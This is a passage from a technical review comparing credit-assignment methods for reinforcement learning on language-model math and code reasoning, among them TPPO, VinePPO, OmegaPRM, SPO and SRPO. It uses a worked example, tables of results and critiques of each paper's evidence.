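To fix this, Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each answer (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The critic's error, measured against the sampled values, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.5% to 50.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

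Up to eight points also worked well with the smaller model, but the benefit mostly disappeared with 16 or 64. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three predictions, so that penalty can't be the whole explanation. The spacing between points also seems to matter.

### Testing whether critics notice a false step

*TPPO* (October 2026) most directly tests whether a critic's predictions move in the right direction. At five stages of training, the researchers took 64 problems, had the model write eight answers to each, and marked nine points in every answer, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They sampled 128 continuations from each point and used the share that succeeded as the point's value. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this sampled value between neighboring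 points.

An ordinary PPO critic got the direction of the change in value right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. In one answer, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, then falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992 at that claim, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. The fall means that nearly every continuation from before the claim succeeded and nearly every one from after it failed.

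An ordinary critic probably performs near chance here because it predicts the value of each prefix separately and is trained on targets that are identical throughout an answer. Its prediction errors can easily exceed the real difference between two neighboring points. The test is also harsh, because many small changes in the sampled values are noise. With 128 continuations, the standard error of a value near 0.5 is about 0.04, so even a perfect critic would get some directions "wrong". But noise doesn't explain a result below 50%, which suggests that the predictions drifted systematically in the wrong direction late in training.

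### A critic that adds up evidence

TPPO, short for tracking-value PPO, changes what the critic predicts at each token. The odds of success are V/(1 − V), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, writing token a after prefix s changes the log-odds by

ln [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

The numerator is the token's probability among continuations that succeed, and the denominator is its probability among those that fail. The same formula applies to whole steps. In the coat example, the false premise lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1, so the odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.11. The premise is 13.5 times as common in continuations that fail as in those that succeed, and the log-odds fall by 2.6.

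TPPO's critic outputs one number for each token and adds these numbers to get the log-odds, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. Training compares each probability with the final outcome using cross-entropy loss, so the method needs no step labels or extra continuations.

This structure doesn't guarantee that the numbers match the true evidence. In a failed answer, the training signal for each token's number is the sum of the predicted probabilities from that token onwards. One failure therefore lowers the earliest numbers most, wherever the error is. Like an ordinary critic, TPPO's critic has to compare many answers to learn that the false premise caused the failure.

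The researchers isolated the effect of this design by training different critics on answers from the same fixed model. An ordinary critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time, and TPPO's critic 52.7%. When they counted only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.2% and 53.9%. TPPO's critic is better than chance, but far from reliable at detecting whether a segment helped or hurt.

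### What explains TPPO's higher scores?

Despite this modest accuracy, models trained with TPPO improved much more than those trained with PPO. Average accuracy on the same seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

One explanation for TPPO's gains has little to do with finding faulty steps. The main experiments use λ = 1, so a token's advantage is the outcome minus the predicted value. An ordinary critic can predict a value above 1, which would give tokens in a correct answer a negative advantage and discourage them. A sigmoid prevents this by keeping predictions below 1. Adding a sigmoid and cross-entropy loss to an ordinary critic improved accuracy, but not as much as TPPO did, so the cumulative design also contributes. With squared error, however, the cumulative design worked poorly and deteriorated early in training.

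The paper also reports that TPPO's advantages had the right sign much more often than PPO's, which seems to show better credit assignment. It checked each sign against the outcome minus the sampled value. If every continuation from a point ends the same way as the original answer, that difference is exactly 0, and any nonzero advantage counts as wrong. Such points were more common in answers from the PPO-trained model. The table compares the reported gain with the difference between the two models in how often the sampled value changed from one point to the next.

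| Training steps | TPPO's gain in advantage-sign accuracy | TPPO's lead in share of segments where the value changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 19.0 points |

The columns are so close that most of the apparent improvement probably reflects how often each model's answers were already certain to succeed or fail. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that TPPO's critic assigns credit better.

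A comparison with *SPPO* shows that changes in an ordinary critic's predictions within an answer help little. SPPO estimates the chance of success once for each problem and uses that estimate at every token. In the TPPO experiments, it scored 35.6% and 38.0% with the two models, slightly better than PPO. TPPO scored higher than both, so its changing predictions may still help. The direction test counts every change equally, so a critic that detected only a few large drops could score near 50% and still improve training.

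TPPO also outperformed PPO at λ = 0, where credit comes only from the change in prediction across each segment. This result is the best evidence that its local credit is useful. On AIME problems, its predictions were closer to the sampled values than PPO's at every position tested. A more accurate baseline reduces training noise even when it doesn't locate the error, which probably explains much of the gain.

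### Eligibility traces without a critic

Another group of methods keeps the eligibility trace but drops the critic. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses the eligibility-trace form of GAE but replaces every TD error with the answer's uniform GRPO advantage, A.

This replacement removes the information that traces normally carry. In an answer of T tokens, token j receives A from its own position, λA from the next, λ²A from the one after, and so on to the end. Ignoring clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, its total credit is

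A(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−j)) = A × (1 − λ^(T−j+1)) / (1 − λ)

Within one answer, the formula's result depends only on a token's position. The last token gets A, and a token far from the end gets about A/(1 − λ), which is 10A at λ = 0.9 and 100A at λ = 0.99. The table applies the formula to the failed coat chain, treating each step as one token and using the GRPO advantage of −0.77 from the earlier group of eight.

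| Step | GRPO | GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77 | −3.61 |
| 2 (false premise) | −0.77 | −3.15 |
| 3 | −0.77 | −2.65 |
| 4 | −0.77 | −2.09 |
| 5 | −0.77 | −1.46 |
| 6 (failure surfaces) | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The false premise gets more blame than the steps after it, but the sound first step gets even more. The result would be the same if the error were at step 5. As with GRPO, the model can learn which premise was false only from differences between answers. Clipping changes the totals, but it depends on how much a token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answer, not on whether the token was correct.

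GRPO-λ nevertheless beat GRPO in its own paper's experiments, raising average accuracy on five math benchmarks by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These experiments provide little evidence about long chains, because answers were capped at 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model. To keep training stable, the method also raised every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, so failed answers had little influence. The paper lists this limit for GRPO-λ only, so some of the improvement may come from the limit rather than the traces.

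*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GRPO-λ without that limit. GRPO-λ scored about 0.5 points lower than GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, 5.3 points higher on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 points lower on Qwen3-8B.

### Giving extra credit to uncertain tokens

Mou and colleagues' own method, S-trace, bases the extra credit on entropy as well as position. A token's *entropy* is high when the model gave several possible tokens a substantial probability at that point. The 20% of tokens in an answer with the highest entropy receive credit from later tokens in addition to their own, and the rest receive only their own. At λ = 0.9, a selected token far from the end has a total weight of about 10, compared with 1 for an unselected token.

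If the model's only uncertainty was between 0.9P and 0.88P, S-trace would select only step 2 of the coat problem, giving that step −3.15 and every other step −0.77. This is much closer to the right division of blame. S-trace also changes clipping so that a selected token can still receive credit through later tokens when clipping removes its own credit.

Pass@16 is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Averaged over five math benchmarks, S-trace's pass@16 was 1.8 points higher than GRPO's on Qwen3-1.7B and 6.2 points higher on Qwen3-4B, and its answers were shorter. On Qwen3-8B, S-trace averaged 49.2% on three harder benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.6%, but S-trace scored 11 points lower on the 2024 AIME.

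Choosing the tokens at random gave 61.1% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 64.7% for choosing by entropy and about 58.5% for GRPO. Entropy therefore helps, but random selection, which ignores what the tokens contain, still achieves over 40% of the gain over GRPO. These experiments limited answers to about 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, so they also did not test very long chains.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is only loosely related to error. If the model is unsure whether to begin a sentence with "So" or "Then" and the final answer is wrong, S-trace would multiply the blame for that choice. It would do the same to a correct step that the model was unsure about. But if the model wrote the false premise "20% off and 10% on make 10% off" with complete confidence, S-trace would give that premise no extra blame.

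## What is learned by restarting a chain from intermediate steps?

A token's position and entropy are only indirect evidence of where an answer went wrong. A more direct way to test a step is to have the model finish the problem several times from the prefix that ends just before the step and several times from the prefix that includes it, then compare the success rates. Returning to an earlier prefix is called a *reset*, and each new completion from there is called a *continuation*.

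### Estimating value by counting successes

If k of n continuations from a prefix reach the right answer, k/n is a Monte Carlo estimate of that prefix's value. The estimate needs no critic and is unbiased for any n.

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that most reinforcement-learning environments allow a reset only to the starting state. With text, resetting to an intermediate step only requires feeding the prefix back to the model, but Zhang notes that this does not undo anything an agent has done outside the text.

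The main weakness is sampling noise. The standard error of the estimate is

√(V(1 − V)/n)

which is largest at V = 0.5. An advantage is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2 when both values are near 0.5. The last column of the table uses two standard errors as a rough threshold for a fall that is unlikely to be chance.

| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of one value | Standard error of a difference | Detectable fall |
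|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In the coat problem, the false premise lowers the stronger model's value from 0.6 to 0.1. With eight continuations per prefix, this drop is about 2.5 standard errors, so it would usually stand out. The weaker model's value falls from 0.375 to 0.05, a drop of 1.7 standard errors with eight continuations and 4.9 with 64.

Long chains also produce more false alarms. If the true value stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses eight continuations, the estimate will fall by 0.5 or more from one step to the next about 4% of the time. A chain with 50 harmless steps would contain about two such falls. The problem is smaller when values are close to 0 or 1, because nearly all continuations end the same way.

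### Labeling steps automatically

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used continuations to train a process reward model (PRM) without human labels. A separate model, the *completer*, wrote eight continuations from each step of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. A step's *soft label* is the share of its continuations that reach the correct answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

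Because both labels depend on whether the completer can still reach the answer, they are open to two kinds of error:

- **A flawed step looks sound** because the completer recovers from it. In the coat problem, it might write 0.9P and then notice that the tax applies to the reduced price.
- **A sound step looks flawed** because the problem is so hard that no continuation succeeds.

The table shows how often hard labels would make each error, assuming a value of 0.1 after the false premise and 0.01 after a sound step on a very hard problem.

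| Continuations | False premise labeled sound | Sound step labeled flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 96% |
| 8 | 57% | 92% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 53% |

More continuations make the second error rarer but the first more common. Soft labels partly avoid this tradeoff, because the false premise gets a label near 0.1 however many continuations there are. But they can't distinguish a false premise on an easy problem from a sound step on a hard one if both have a value of 0.1.

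Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the labels were 86% accurate at four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and they attribute the drop to flawed steps being labelled sound. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgments as the number of continuations grew. The comparison covers only easy problems, so it provides little evidence of how often sound steps are labelled flawed on hard ones.

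A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which makes a flawed prefix look better than it is. This could be common on hard problems, given that ProcessBench's annotators found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers.

Noisy labels can still be useful in training. Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM to reward each step in PPO, and Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned reward for the whole answer reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

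### Finding the first error by binary search

Testing every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the chain.

Suppose a failed chain has 16 steps and the first error is at step 7. The search proceeds as follows, with eight continuations at each test:

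1. After step 8, no continuation succeeds, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
2. After step 4, some succeed, so it is in steps 5 to 8.
3. After step 6, some succeed, so it is in step 7 or 8.
4. After step 7, none succeeds, so it is step 7.

The search takes 4 × 8 = 32 continuations. Testing after each of the first 15 steps would take 15 × 8 = 120 (the full chain needs no test because its answer is already known to be wrong). The difference grows for longer chains, because the number of tests in the search rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

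Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives. That is, at least one continuation must succeed from every prefix that ends before the error, and none may succeed from any prefix that includes it.

This assumption is much stronger than it looks. If the value is 0.6 before step 7 and 0.1 after it, as in the coat problem, eight continuations from a flawed prefix all fail only 43% of the time. The search above identifies step 7 only if all eight fail both after step 8 and after step 7, which happens about 19% of the time. If a continuation succeeds after step 8, the search moves to the second half of the chain and never returns to the first, so it identifies a step after the real error. This is the mistake that a method for delayed errors most needs to avoid.

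Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model, which should reduce both kinds of labeling error. They also trained their PRM on soft labels, and it classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. But Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels when they used their PRM to choose among answers.

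OmegaPRM also saves its continuations in a tree. It selects wrong answers that began from prefixes with a high success rate, then searches them for their first errors. With the same amount of compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. For 16-step chains, binary search alone reduces compute only about fourfold, so much of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing continuations.

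The paper reports that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of this rise came from voting among 64 answers. An ordinary majority vote reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added the last 2.2 points. Weighting them by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels gave 67.6%.

### Replacing the critic during training

VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses continuations to calculate advantages during training, without a PRM. For each step in a training answer, it samples nine continuations from the prefix that ends just before the step and nine from the prefix that includes it. The second group's success rate minus the first's is the advantage assigned to every token in the step. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them.

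One example in the VinePPO paper contains a delayed error. The problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4). In its second step, the model proposes to find f(4), when it should find the x for which f(x) = 4. It correctly calculates f(4) = 5, but then makes another mistake by substituting 5 for x in 5 − 4x, and answers −15 instead of −9. VinePPO gave the second step an advantage of −0.6 and every later step an advantage of 0, much as the accurate critic did in the coat problem. The later mistake got no blame because, as the researchers note, the model could no longer solve the problem after the second step.

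In another example, a correct solution that adds two fractions, one routine step received −0.3 and the next received +0.4, though the researchers note that neither was a real mistake or insight. An unlucky set of nine continuations from the point between the two steps would produce this pattern, because a low estimate there lowers the first step's score and raises the second's. Such noise averages out over many answers, so the training signal is still right on average.

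The researchers compared VinePPO's estimates with those of an ordinary PPO critic, using 256 continuations per prefix as the reference. During training, VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time, while the critic improved only gradually to 65%. An estimate from nine continuations can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore suggests that most prefixes had values near 0 or 1.

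The critic's errors grew as the chain progressed, while VinePPO's shrank. Among five next steps sampled from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training, and VinePPO picked it much more reliably.

VinePPO reached higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both GSM8K and MATH, and its lead over PPO was larger on MATH. The table compares the resources VinePPO and PPO used for training on MATH.

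| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in total time to match it | 3.0-fold | 1.51-fold |

The figures for the smaller model aren't quite consistent, because taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times slower, would reduce the time only 1.9-fold. VinePPO was faster either way. It also saves the 112 GB of memory that a critic needs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

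Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's improvement over PPO to better value estimates, but their comparison also changed how advantages were computed. Their PPO runs used λ = 1, while VinePPO subtracts neighboring values, as one-step TD does, which avoids the extra noise that λ = 1 brings. The results therefore don't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

Restarting from every step takes more computation in long chains. At nine continuations per prefix, an eight-step solution needs 72 continuations and a 50-step solution needs 450, each of which is also likely to be longer. Samanta and colleagues limit the computation by resetting only to a step that the model itself identifies as wrong.

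### Sharing continuations across segments

A method can also save samples by estimating the value at fewer points. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides answers into segments, which need not end where a sentence or thought ends. The method, SPO, has one version for short answers and another for long ones.

SPO-chain, the version for short answers, ends a segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and samples nine continuations from each boundary. This assumes that the value is unlikely to change where the model had only one plausible next token. In one wrong answer, the model multiplied the price of a maple tree by 600, the number of pine trees, when there were only 24 maples. The "6" of "600" was one of these low-probability tokens. SPO then applies a *probability mask*, which gives a segment's credit only to its low-probability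 tokens. A false premise that the model wrote with complete confidence would therefore receive no blame, just as it would receive no extra blame under S-trace.

On GSM8K, Guo and colleagues tested SPO-chain and GRPO with and without the mask, using RhoMath 1.1B.

| Method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit added 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 points with it. Training only on the tokens the model was uncertain about therefore provides much of SPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO, without any continuations.

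SPO-tree, the version for long answers, builds a tree of answers. In the main experiments, the model writes six openings for each problem, six second segments after each opening, and six endings after each of those, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 answers. A segment's value is the average reward of the answers that contain it. Its advantage is calculated by subtracting the average value of the six segments that share its prefix from its own value.

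Every segment with a nonzero advantage can serve as training data, so the model learns from the same samples used to estimate the values. Sharing prefixes also reduces the number of tokens generated. With segments of 600 tokens and answers of 2,000, the tree contains 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate answers.

SPO-tree assigns credit most precisely to early segments. It estimates the value after the first segment from 36 answers and the value after the second from six, but each ending has only its own result. The ending is also a single segment, however long it is. In a 10,000-token answer, SPO-tree could trace an error in the first 1,200 tokens to a 600-token segment, but it would spread the blame for any later error over the remaining 8,800 tokens.

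Guo and colleagues compared SPO-tree with GRPO on MATH500, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B. They trained with limits of about 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead nearly disappears when the model has room for a long answer. In this experiment, SPO-tree mainly helped the model finish sooner and had little effect on which problems it could solve. GRPO ran without the probability mask, so some of the difference may come from the mask.

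### Dividing credit with Shapley values

All these methods judge steps in the order the model wrote them, which can be unfair when the effects of two steps overlap. In the earlier example, 0.9P and a misread question are each enough to cause failure, but the value has already fallen to 0 at 0.9P, so the later misreading gets no blame.

The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, instead averages each step's effect over every possible order of the steps. Whichever mistake comes first, 0.9P or the misreading, lowers the value from 1 to 0, and the second changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each mistake −0.5.

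*SCAR* (2025) used Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the parts of a response. In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply Shapley values to reasoning by rearranging the steps of an answer into alternative chains and measuring what each step contributes. The method can also shorten chains by removing steps that receive no credit. Li, Cao and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO, VinePPO and SPO across seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to 11.6% over the basic methods, and token use fell by up to 18.1%.

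Reordering is less natural when steps depend on one another. In the coat problem, "So P = 176/0.9" makes little sense before the model has written 0.9P. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from two for two steps to 720 for six.

### Scoring steps without new continuations

Some recent methods try to get similar information without sampling from every prefix. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a value model that estimates the value of a prefix using other answers to the same problem and their rewards. These provide information about what counts as correct and how the current model tends to reason. The paper reports that this value model is much more accurate than one without this information.

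Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer and to several wrong ones. If q is the problem, s the step, A the right answer and B a wrong answer, the score is

[ln P(A | q, s) − ln P(A | q)] − average over B of [ln P(B | q, s) − ln P(B | q)]

A good step makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false premise in the coat problem lowers the probability of $200 from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises that of $195.56 from 0.2 to 0.6. If $195.56 is the only wrong answer, the score is the change in the log probability of $200 minus the change in that of $195.56, or −1.10 − 1.10 = −2.20. The model doesn't have to finish the solution, so a later recovery from the premise can't hide the error.

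Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on 80,000 solutions, using either these contrastive labels or soft labels from eight continuations per step. The contrastive labels took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that the soft labels required. On ProcessBench, the average F1 score was 34.6 with contrastive labels and 27.7 with soft labels. The table shows how often each PRM located the first error in a flawed solution and how often it approved a sound one.

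| Problems | Errors located, continuation labels | Errors located, contrastive labels | Sound solutions approved, continuation labels | Sound solutions approved, contrastive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.2% | 35.7% | 85.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 25.9% | 29.0% | 76.8% | 62.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.7% | 15.9% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 11.5% | 17.5% | 53.9% | 42.3% |

The PRM trained on continuation labels missed at least about three-quarters of the errors in every set. Contrastive labels helped most on GSM8K, probably because the model that wrote the continuations, Qwen3-8B-Base, could easily recover from errors in grade-school problems, which made many flawed steps look sound. On MATH, the two F1 scores were almost equal (38.8 and 39.6) because the contrastive PRM located slightly more errors but also rejected more sound solutions.

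Lee and colleagues also improved continuation labels by adding the change in success rate under a second model, which raised the average F1 score to 36.6. This version took more time than ordinary continuation labels and generated more than twice as many tokens.

Contrastive labels were noisy for the earliest steps, where the model is still far from an answer. Lee and colleagues therefore labeled the first step with continuations and the rest with contrastive scores. This combination averaged 36.8, the highest in their comparison, and took 30% of the time needed for continuation labels.

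## Can a model locate its own first error and train from there?

A training method can use less compute than sampling continuations from every step by asking the model which step of its failed chain went wrong first, then sampling only from the prefix just before that step. This works only if the model can find its own error and has a reasonable chance of doing better the second time.

### How SRPO works

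Samanta and colleagues call their version of this plan *self-reset policy optimization* (SRPO). In its standard form, it handles each training problem as follows:

1. The model answers the problem until one attempt fails. SRPO sets this failed chain aside, and four other attempts form an ordinary GRPO group.
2. The model rereads the failed chain as a numbered list of steps. The prompt tells it that the final answer is wrong and asks for the originating step, not the surfacing step. The model must reply with a single step number and must not solve the problem again.
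3. SRPO resets to the prefix before that step, and the model writes four continuations.
4. Each continuation earns a reward for its final answer, and the GRPO formula turns the four rewards into advantages.
5. The update applies these advantages only to the text after the reset. SRPO *masks* the shared prefix, so the prefix gets neither credit nor blame.

In the coat problem, suppose the model correctly identifies step 2 as its first error and writes four new continuations from step 1, "Let P be the original price." If one continuation writes 0.88P and reaches $200 while the other three write 0.9P again, the successful one gets an advantage of +1.73, the others get −0.58 each, and step 1 correctly gets none.

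However, SRPO still gives every step within a continuation the same credit. A correct division that follows the false premise 0.9P gets the same −0.58 as the premise. SRPO also never trains on the original failed chain, so it penalizes the false premise only when a continuation repeats it.

The advantages in a GRPO group mostly cancel on a shared prefix even without the mask, so masking removes only the remainder. It also reduces the length by which the training loss divides each advantage, which strengthens the signal for each unmasked token. In a coding experiment, the signal per token was typically 1.21 times as strong after a reset as in ordinary answers to the same problem.

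The effect of a wrong guess depends on whether it is too early or too late. If the model names step 1, it restarts from the bare problem, which is the same as making a fresh attempt. If it names step 3, the prefix still contains the mistaken 0.9P. The value at that point is 0.05, so all four continuations fail about 81% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal. If one succeeds, training reinforces noticing the mistake but doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

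*Random-reset policy optimization* (RRPO) is the same method, but it resets at a random step instead of the one the model guesses. In the six-step coat chain, only a reset before step 1 or step 2 gives a prefix free of the error, so RRPO would pick one of those a third of the time.

### What would perfect localization be worth?

Samanta and colleagues compare the two kinds of reset in a theorem about *conservative policy iteration*, an algorithm from 2002. In each round, the algorithm resets to sampled states, estimates which actions are better than the current policy's choices, and shifts the policy slightly towards them.

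A prefix is *improvable* if some next step has an advantage of at least τ. The probability that a prefix drawn at random from the model's own chains is improvable is p. The theorem compares random resets with resets chosen by an *oracle*, a perfect test of whether a prefix is improvable.

| | Samples needed per round | Guaranteed improvement per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets | N/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8HR) |
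| Oracle resets | N/τ² | τ²p/(16HR) |

H is the number of steps, R is the largest possible reward at a step, and N is a factor common to both methods. The oracle multiplies the number of samples needed by p² and the guaranteed improvement by about 1/p. If one prefix in ten is improvable, the oracle needs a hundredth of the samples, and the guaranteed improvement is ten times as large if we ignore the constants 8 and 16, or five times as large if we include them.

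The oracle version needs fewer samples because its signal is stronger. Most random resets land where there is little to gain, so the average benefit they measure is about p times the benefit at an improvable prefix. With the same noise, a signal one-tenth as strong takes a hundred times as many samples to measure. The oracle version also produces a larger improvement because it changes the policy only at improvable prefixes, which disturbs the rest of the model's behavior less and makes a larger step safe.

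The theorem assumes that the oracle makes no mistakes and that consulting it takes little compute compared with sampling continuations. It also guarantees a large benefit only when p is small, and p may not be small in written reasoning. After writing 0.9P, the model could still write "Wait, the tax applies only to the reduced price", and that step would have a large advantage. Every prefix in the failed coat chain is therefore improvable under the formal definition, and an oracle would have nothing to filter out. The theorem explains why targeted resets can help, but it doesn't predict how much SRPO should gain over RRPO.

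### Does SRPO beat random resets in practice?

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo-3 7B on 400 olympiad math problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in math, science and commonsense reasoning. Each method used about eight answers or continuations per problem. SRPO scored best on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over three training runs.

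| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad math | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
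| OLMo-3 7B | CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

These results are odd for a method meant to improve reasoning by finding errors. Qwen did not improve under any of these methods on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, and the large gains came in subjects that the training problems hardly touch. This may be partly because the models got better at following the required format, one short step at a time with a marked final answer. A model that doesn't follow the format can lose many points at once, which would also explain why some methods' results varied so much from run to run.

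SRPO was usually more stable than RRPO, and with OLMo it was far better on several benchmarks. With Qwen, the difference on physics was well within the spread across runs.

The coding results are clearer. On 383 medium-difficulty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO, and it matched their pass rates two to three times faster. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the choice of reset point accounts for the gain. But training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the model got better at new problems.

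SRPO also took about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO over the same number of training steps, because the continuations can't start until the model has picked out a reasoning step. If "two to three times faster" refers to training steps, as it seems to, SRPO is about 1.3 to 2 times faster in training time.

### How often does the model find the right step?

SRPO builds on an earlier experiment that involved no training. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters could find the first error in their own failed chains. The models wrote their reasoning in self-contained steps, then looked for the error either in that text or, for comparison, in the same text without step boundaries. Three Claude models provided the reference answers, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

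Depending on the model, the chosen point was at or before the first error in 36% to 90% of chains when the steps were numbered, and in 17% to 67% when they were not. Larger models matched the reference more exactly, while smaller ones more often chose a step after the error. Continuations from prefixes without the error were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as those from prefixes that contained it.

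The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so they were not simply choosing step 1 every time, which could also score well on the first measure. The result qualifies the earlier finding by Tyen and others that models cannot locate their own reasoning errors. Knowing that an answer is wrong is a separate difficulty. When the models had to judge this for themselves, they corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. SRPO avoids this problem by using the outcome reward to identify failed chains.

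For SRPO, Samanta and colleagues compared the reset points chosen by the trained OLMo model on coding problems with those chosen by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the OLMo model's resets were at or before the step Claude identified. In those cases, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the reset came after that step. Some of this difference may be because errors are easier to find in easier problems.

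Even a well-placed reset therefore produced no successes about 71% of the time. At the start of training, only 3.9% of continuations after a reset passed, and in 87.5% of the groups all four continuations had the same outcome, which gives GRPO no training signal. After 11 training steps, these figures had improved to 12.5% and 65.6%. Groups of fresh answers to the same problems had uniform outcomes less often, between 31% and 66% of the time. This may be why SRPO worked best when it used half of its eight samples for fresh answers. Versions that used all eight for continuations did worse on most benchmarks.

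Late resets do badly because the error stays in the text that the model continues from. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a flawed draft continues to harm a model's reasoning even after the model has recognized the draft as wrong, so pointing out the error may not be enough. The paper's remedy is to train a model to start over when it detects an error, and a reset goes further by deleting the error from the text.

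Starting after the error can still be useful for teaching recovery. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes problems that a model almost always solves and trains the model to continue from prefixes of its rare failures. One version chooses prefixes from which the model succeeds about half the time, so a group of sampled continuations is likely to contain both successes and failures.

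### Where do first errors occur in long chains?

SRPO's chains had at most 20 steps, and the coding chains averaged about 17. Many failed chains are much longer. In the set that Yang and colleagues examined, where more than 60% of first errors came after step 50, a step was a paragraph and a whole answer averaged nearly 7,000 tokens. (Another passage of their paper puts the share at over 70%.)

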